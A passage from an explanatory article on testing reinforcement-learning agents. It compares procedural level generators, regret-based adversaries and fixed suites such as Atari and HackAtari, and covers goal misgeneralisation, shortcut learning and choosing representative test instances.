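They also tried training methods based on regret, which is the best possible return on a level minus the policy's return there. An adversary finds levels with high regret, and the agent trains on them. A mouse that always runs to the corner has high regret whenever the cheese is elsewhere, so the adversary selects more of those levels. When the adversary used the exact best possible return, its most flexible version prevented the fault at every positive value of α tested, down to one level in 100,000. With an estimate instead, the same version did worse than random sampling in the keys-and-chests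 task.

Even when an adversary selects levels by regret, someone still has to choose what varies, such as the position of the cheese, and write a program that can vary it. The adversary can select only levels that the generator or its editing program can produce. When the training distribution contained no distinguishing levels, the method worked only if the edits could create some.

### What do agents pursue when training leaves the goal open?

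An agent that trains only on red crosses could learn to seek red objects, crosses or anything that isn't a wall. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) studied this ambiguity with 298 agents in small mazes. Each agent trained in one or two stages of three million steps, with one coloured shape as the goal in each stage. Some agents also trained with a distractor, a second object that had no effect on the reward. The researchers then put two objects in each maze and recorded which one the agent reached first, running 100 episodes for each of the 276 possible pairs of 24 objects.

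Nothing in training determined how an agent should choose between two unfamiliar objects, so its choices could have been erratic. Brown and Young checked this by giving each object a score V for each agent and assuming that

P(A before B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(V_A − V_B)).

Under this rule the odds multiply, so an agent that prefers A to B by 3 to 1 and B to C by 2 to 1 should prefer A to C by 6 to 1. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more popular object in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. The agents' behaviour was therefore fairly consistent, even in situations that training had not covered.

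Shape usually influenced these choices more than colour. Crosses had the strongest effect, and black, the colour of the maze walls, had the weakest. An agent trained on a red cross preferred crosses to red objects, but one trained on a red diamond preferred red objects to diamonds.

Agents also remained drawn to features of the first goal after a second stage of training, even when the second goal lacked them. If the two goals shared a feature, the agents' preference for it grew stronger and their preference for the new feature developed less. For example, an agent that learns to seek red crosses and then red rings should value red highly but value rings less than it would if the first goal hadn't been red.

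Brown and Young could predict much of this from the list of training goals. Their model had an average prediction error of 0.151, compared with 0.204 for a version that considered only the last stage and 0.368 for one that treated all outcomes as equally likely. A version that included both stages but ignored their order had an error of 0.153, so the order mattered much less than the full set of goals.

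The study used one network design, one learning algorithm and one training run per agent, so the preference for shape may not apply to other agents. But the study shows why a tester needs the agent's training history. An agent that has passed a test of its current goal may still pursue an old one when both are present.

### Chosen ranges, imperfect simulators and familiar generators

Even when a generator varies the right property, its designer has to choose a range. In Packer and colleagues' experiments, PPO balanced every pole, at lengths from 0.25 to 0.75. In *The Impact of Task Underspecification in Evaluating Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jayawardana, Tang and colleagues (2022) used lengths from 0.05 to 5, gravity from 0.1 to 19.6 and wide ranges for three other parameters. They trained a separate PPO policy for each of 576 combinations, which should have made the task easier, but PPO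 reached the top score on only 61% of them.

Neither result measures how well PPO balances poles in general. All four algorithms in the 2022 study struggled with nearly 17% of the combinations, and some of those may be impossible for any controller. The study also weighted all combinations equally, so poles in almost no gravity counted as much as poles in normal gravity. Publishing the score for each combination would let readers apply the ranges and weights that suit their purpose.

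A second problem is that all the instances share the simulator's errors, so adding more instances doesn't remove them. Suppose a simulator makes a policy look 5 points better than it would be in reality. In the earlier invented example, the standard error was 2.2 points with 100 environments and 1.1 with 1,000. The typical total error is the square root of the sum of the squared bias and the squared standard error, so it falls only from 5.5 to 5.1 points.

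Taboga and colleagues cite work on heating and cooling in which policies trained in a carefully calibrated EnergyPlus simulation ran directly in real buildings, but also a review of more than 100 field deployments that found inconsistent energy savings. They argue that training on a range of buildings that includes the target reduces the need for an accurate model of each one. This is plausible for differences the simulator can represent, such as insulation, but varying the insulation won't prepare a policy for a jammed air vent if the simulator's vents always work.

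Designers can also learn a public generator's rules and tune their agents to them, which the open protocol allows. Taboga and colleagues warn that a whole field can overfit a benchmark by using it repeatedly. Replacing the generator every few years would reduce this risk but make old and new scores harder to compare.

### The case for fixed suites

The most popular fixed suite is the Arcade Learning Environment, a collection of Atari games from the 1970s and 1980s. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) attributes its popularity to varied challenges, modest computing needs and freedom from experimenter bias. This freedom from bias is an advantage over many generators. Atari's programmers wrote the games for human players, whereas Whiteson and colleagues designed the distribution in their tile-coding experiment to favour the method they were testing.

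Fixed games make scores from different years easier to compare, because nobody has to rerun the old algorithms, but the test procedure has to stay the same too. PPO scored 1,838 on Kangaroo after 10 million frames of training in the study by Delfosse and colleagues. It scored 13,525 after 200 million frames in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025). A reader who saw only the scores might think that someone had greatly improved the algorithm.

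Fixed suites also need much less compute when each instance requires its own training run. Comparing four algorithms on one task, with five runs each, takes 20 runs. Repeating this on 164 instances takes 3,280. If each run took 30 GPU-hours, as Langosco and colleagues needed for each CoinRun agent, the total would rise from 600 GPU-hours to 98,400. The difference is much smaller in a zero-shot test, where one trained policy can play all the instances.

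Hand-made tasks can combine skills in ways that a simple generator doesn't. In Frostbite, the player builds an igloo by jumping between moving blocks of ice while avoiding predators. Somebody had to invent that combination, whereas a typical map generator only rearranges pieces its designer supplied.

Established games also have human scores for comparison. Researchers often rescale an agent's score so that random play gets 0 and a professional game tester gets 1. A new generator has no human scores until someone pays people to play its levels.

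Finally, researchers who have studied the same game for years can recognise odd behaviour. They can replay a generated level from its seed, but they won't know it as thoroughly. In Pong, the computer opponent moves its paddle to follow the ball, so an agent can find the ball's height by watching the paddle. Importance maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influence a decision, marked the ball and both paddles, which made the agent appear to be tracking the ball properly. Familiarity with the fixed game helped researchers decide what to test, but they exposed the shortcut only by altering the game, either hiding the opponent or changing how it moved.

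### Can a few instances stand for the whole family?

Using a fixed test to save resources is not worthwhile if it leads to the wrong conclusion. Jayawardana and colleagues checked for this by comparing algorithms on one commonly used instance and on a large family of related ones. They trained a separate policy for each instance, so they tested how well the algorithms learn across the family, not whether one policy can handle all of it. The overall score was a weighted average over the instances.

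Their main example was traffic signals. They used 164 intersections in Salt Lake City and weighted each type by how common it was. The score was the average delay per vehicle divided by the delay under an untuned fixed-time controller, so anything above 1 was worse than that controller. Four of the six methods they compared used deep reinforcement learning. The other two were a tuned fixed-time controller and "max pressure", a simple rule based on how much traffic is on the roads into and out of the intersection.

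The table also includes three standard control tasks. TRPO is a predecessor of PPO, and ARS is a simple random search for good policy weights.

| Task | Instances | Result on the usual instance | Result on the family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signals | 164 | IPPO, a learning method, scores a promising 0.84 | IPPO scores 1.7 and comes last, and both non-learning methods beat all four learning methods |
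| Cart and pole | 576 | PPO, TRPO, DQN and ARS tie with perfect scores | PPO leads, followed by TRPO, DQN and ARS |
| Pendulum | 180 | TRPO leads | Soft Actor-Critic leads |
| HalfCheetah | 120 | PPO is third and TD3 fourth | TD3 is third and PPO fourth |

The traffic result would matter to a city choosing a controller. On the usual intersection, IPPO seemed to reduce delays by 16%, but across the family it increased them by 70%. However, the usual intersection was in Ingolstadt, Germany, and the family was in a different city, so some of the difference may be due to the city rather than the number of intersections tested. Jayawardana and colleagues also warn against treating the result as evidence that reinforcement learning is unsuitable for traffic signals.

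The changes in the other tasks were smaller. In HalfCheetah the top two algorithms kept their places, so testing on one instance would have identified the same best algorithm. In the cart-and-pole task, the usual instance was too easy to reveal differences between the algorithms.

To reduce the cost of testing a whole family, they recommend choosing instances by k-means clustering, a standard way of grouping similar items. For the intersections it works as follows:

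1. Describe each intersection by six numbers: its lanes, speed limit, lane length, traffic flow, left-turn lanes and right-turn lanes.
2. Group similar intersections into as many clusters as the budget allows training runs.
3. Train and test on the real intersection closest to the centre of each cluster.
4. Weight each score by the total weight of all the intersections in that cluster.

For example, if three clusters have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and their central intersections score 0.9, 1.2 and 2.0, the estimate is 0.45 + 0.36 + 0.40 = 1.21.

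Clustering generally gave more accurate and less variable estimates than random sampling. In the traffic study, it became reasonably accurate when it selected half the family. That would halve the number of training runs but still leave 82 per algorithm. The method also assumes that similar intersections produce similar scores, which is doubtful when the algorithms are very sensitive to small changes. Because it picks central examples, it will tend to miss the unusual ones that determine a worst-case score.

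### Between a fixed suite and a generator

Several designs combine some of a generator's variety with some of a fixed suite's stability. The simplest is a published list of instances or seeds. Taboga and colleagues divide their 6,000 generated buildings into public training and test sets. Every algorithm is run on the same buildings, so researchers can compare scores from different years and pair the results building by building. Jayawardana and colleagues also recommend publishing the instances that a study selects. However, designers can tune their agents to a public test list, although this is harder with hundreds of instances than with one.

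A hidden test sample, as in the secret protocol, prevents that kind of tuning but requires someone to run the tests. The organisers can publish each sample after use, as they did after the 2008 competition, and draw a new one for the next round.

A third option is to make a fixed game adjustable. The source code of the Atari games isn't public, so Delfosse and colleagues change the game's memory while it runs. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, ten memory cells store the colours of the cars, and setting them to zero turns every car black. In Pong, they freeze the opponent's paddle whenever the ball is travelling towards the agent. This removes the clue the agent had relied on without making the ball harder to return.

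Blüml and colleagues expanded the collection to more than 224 variations of over 33 games. They concentrated on changes that should make a game easier or leave its difficulty the same. A lower score on a harder game may be due entirely to the extra difficulty, but that explanation is much weaker when the game has become easier. The agents trained only on the original games. The table shows scores for PPO and for IMPALA, a learning algorithm that gathers experience from many copies of a game in parallel.

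| Game and change | PPO, original | PPO, changed | IMPALA, original | IMPALA, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent stops after returning the ball | 18 | −15 | 9 | 6 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or falling coconuts | 13,525 | 0 | 6,244 | 0 |
| Freeway: all cars stopped | 31 | 8 | 33 | 35 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball are red | 391 | 4 | 303 | 76 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 7,225 | 357 | 3,652 | 631 |
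| Space Invaders: shields moved three pixels | 1,406 | 1,158 | 11,514 | 8,252 |

In a comparison of 15 games, each with one change, IMPALA lost more than half its performance in ten of them, and the other deep-learning algorithms lost even more. Roughly 130 people also played these games, each trying one game and its variation. Average human scores rose in 13 games, fell slightly in one and fell clearly only in Ms. Pac-Man. Agents that received a list of objects instead of an image coped well with new colours, but most still did badly when the gameplay changed.

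The results are strong evidence that a high score on the original game doesn't imply a sound method of playing it. Blüml and colleagues chose the 15 changes partly because most agents did badly on them, so the results are weaker evidence of how often agents fail. The comparison with people is also uneven. After practising on the original game, people had 15 minutes with the variation and could adapt to it as they played, whereas the agents were tested zero-shot with frozen policies.

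Drops in score can have different causes. In the 2024 study, PPO agents trained directly on the changed Pong scored 18.1, so the task was learnable and the original agents had learned the wrong thing. But PPO agents trained directly on the safe version of Kangaroo still scored zero after 10 million frames. Without monkeys to punch, an agent gets few early points to learn from, so failure on this version may have as much to do with exploration as with a bad habit from the original game.

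Blüml and colleagues acknowledge that future agents may overfit the published variations and that the variations have no common scale of difficulty. The collection also has no target distribution, so an agent's average score across the variations doesn't estimate its performance in any particular set of conditions. The collection is better suited to finding out what a policy depends on.

### Which test suits which purpose?

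The choice depends mainly on the claim that the researcher wants to make.

| Purpose | Suitable test | Main precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Compare a new algorithm with results from years ago | A fixed suite | Use the same training budget and test settings |
| Find bugs in a new algorithm cheaply | One or two familiar fixed tasks | Don't treat the score as evidence of generality |
| Show that an algorithm can learn many versions of a task | Separate training runs on a weighted sample of the family | Publish the sample and the score on each instance |
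| Show that one policy copes with a known range of conditions | A zero-shot test on new instances from a generator | Justify the ranges and report results near their limits |
| Find out whether a policy relies on a shortcut | Targeted changes to properties that stayed constant in training | Check that the changed task is still solvable |
| Rank competing entries | A hidden sample from a generator | Use enough instances to detect rare failures |
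| Decide whether to use a policy in the real world | A generator based on measurements, followed by trials on the real system | Look for conditions that the simulator can't represent |

A researcher with a limited budget can often add a targeted test without more training. Moving the coin in existing CoinRun levels requires only a few more episodes with the same policy, and it reveals a fault that 100,000 varied training levels didn't prevent. The difficult part is thinking to move the coin. One way to start is to list everything that was the same in every training level, then change the properties that could have helped the agent earn its reward.
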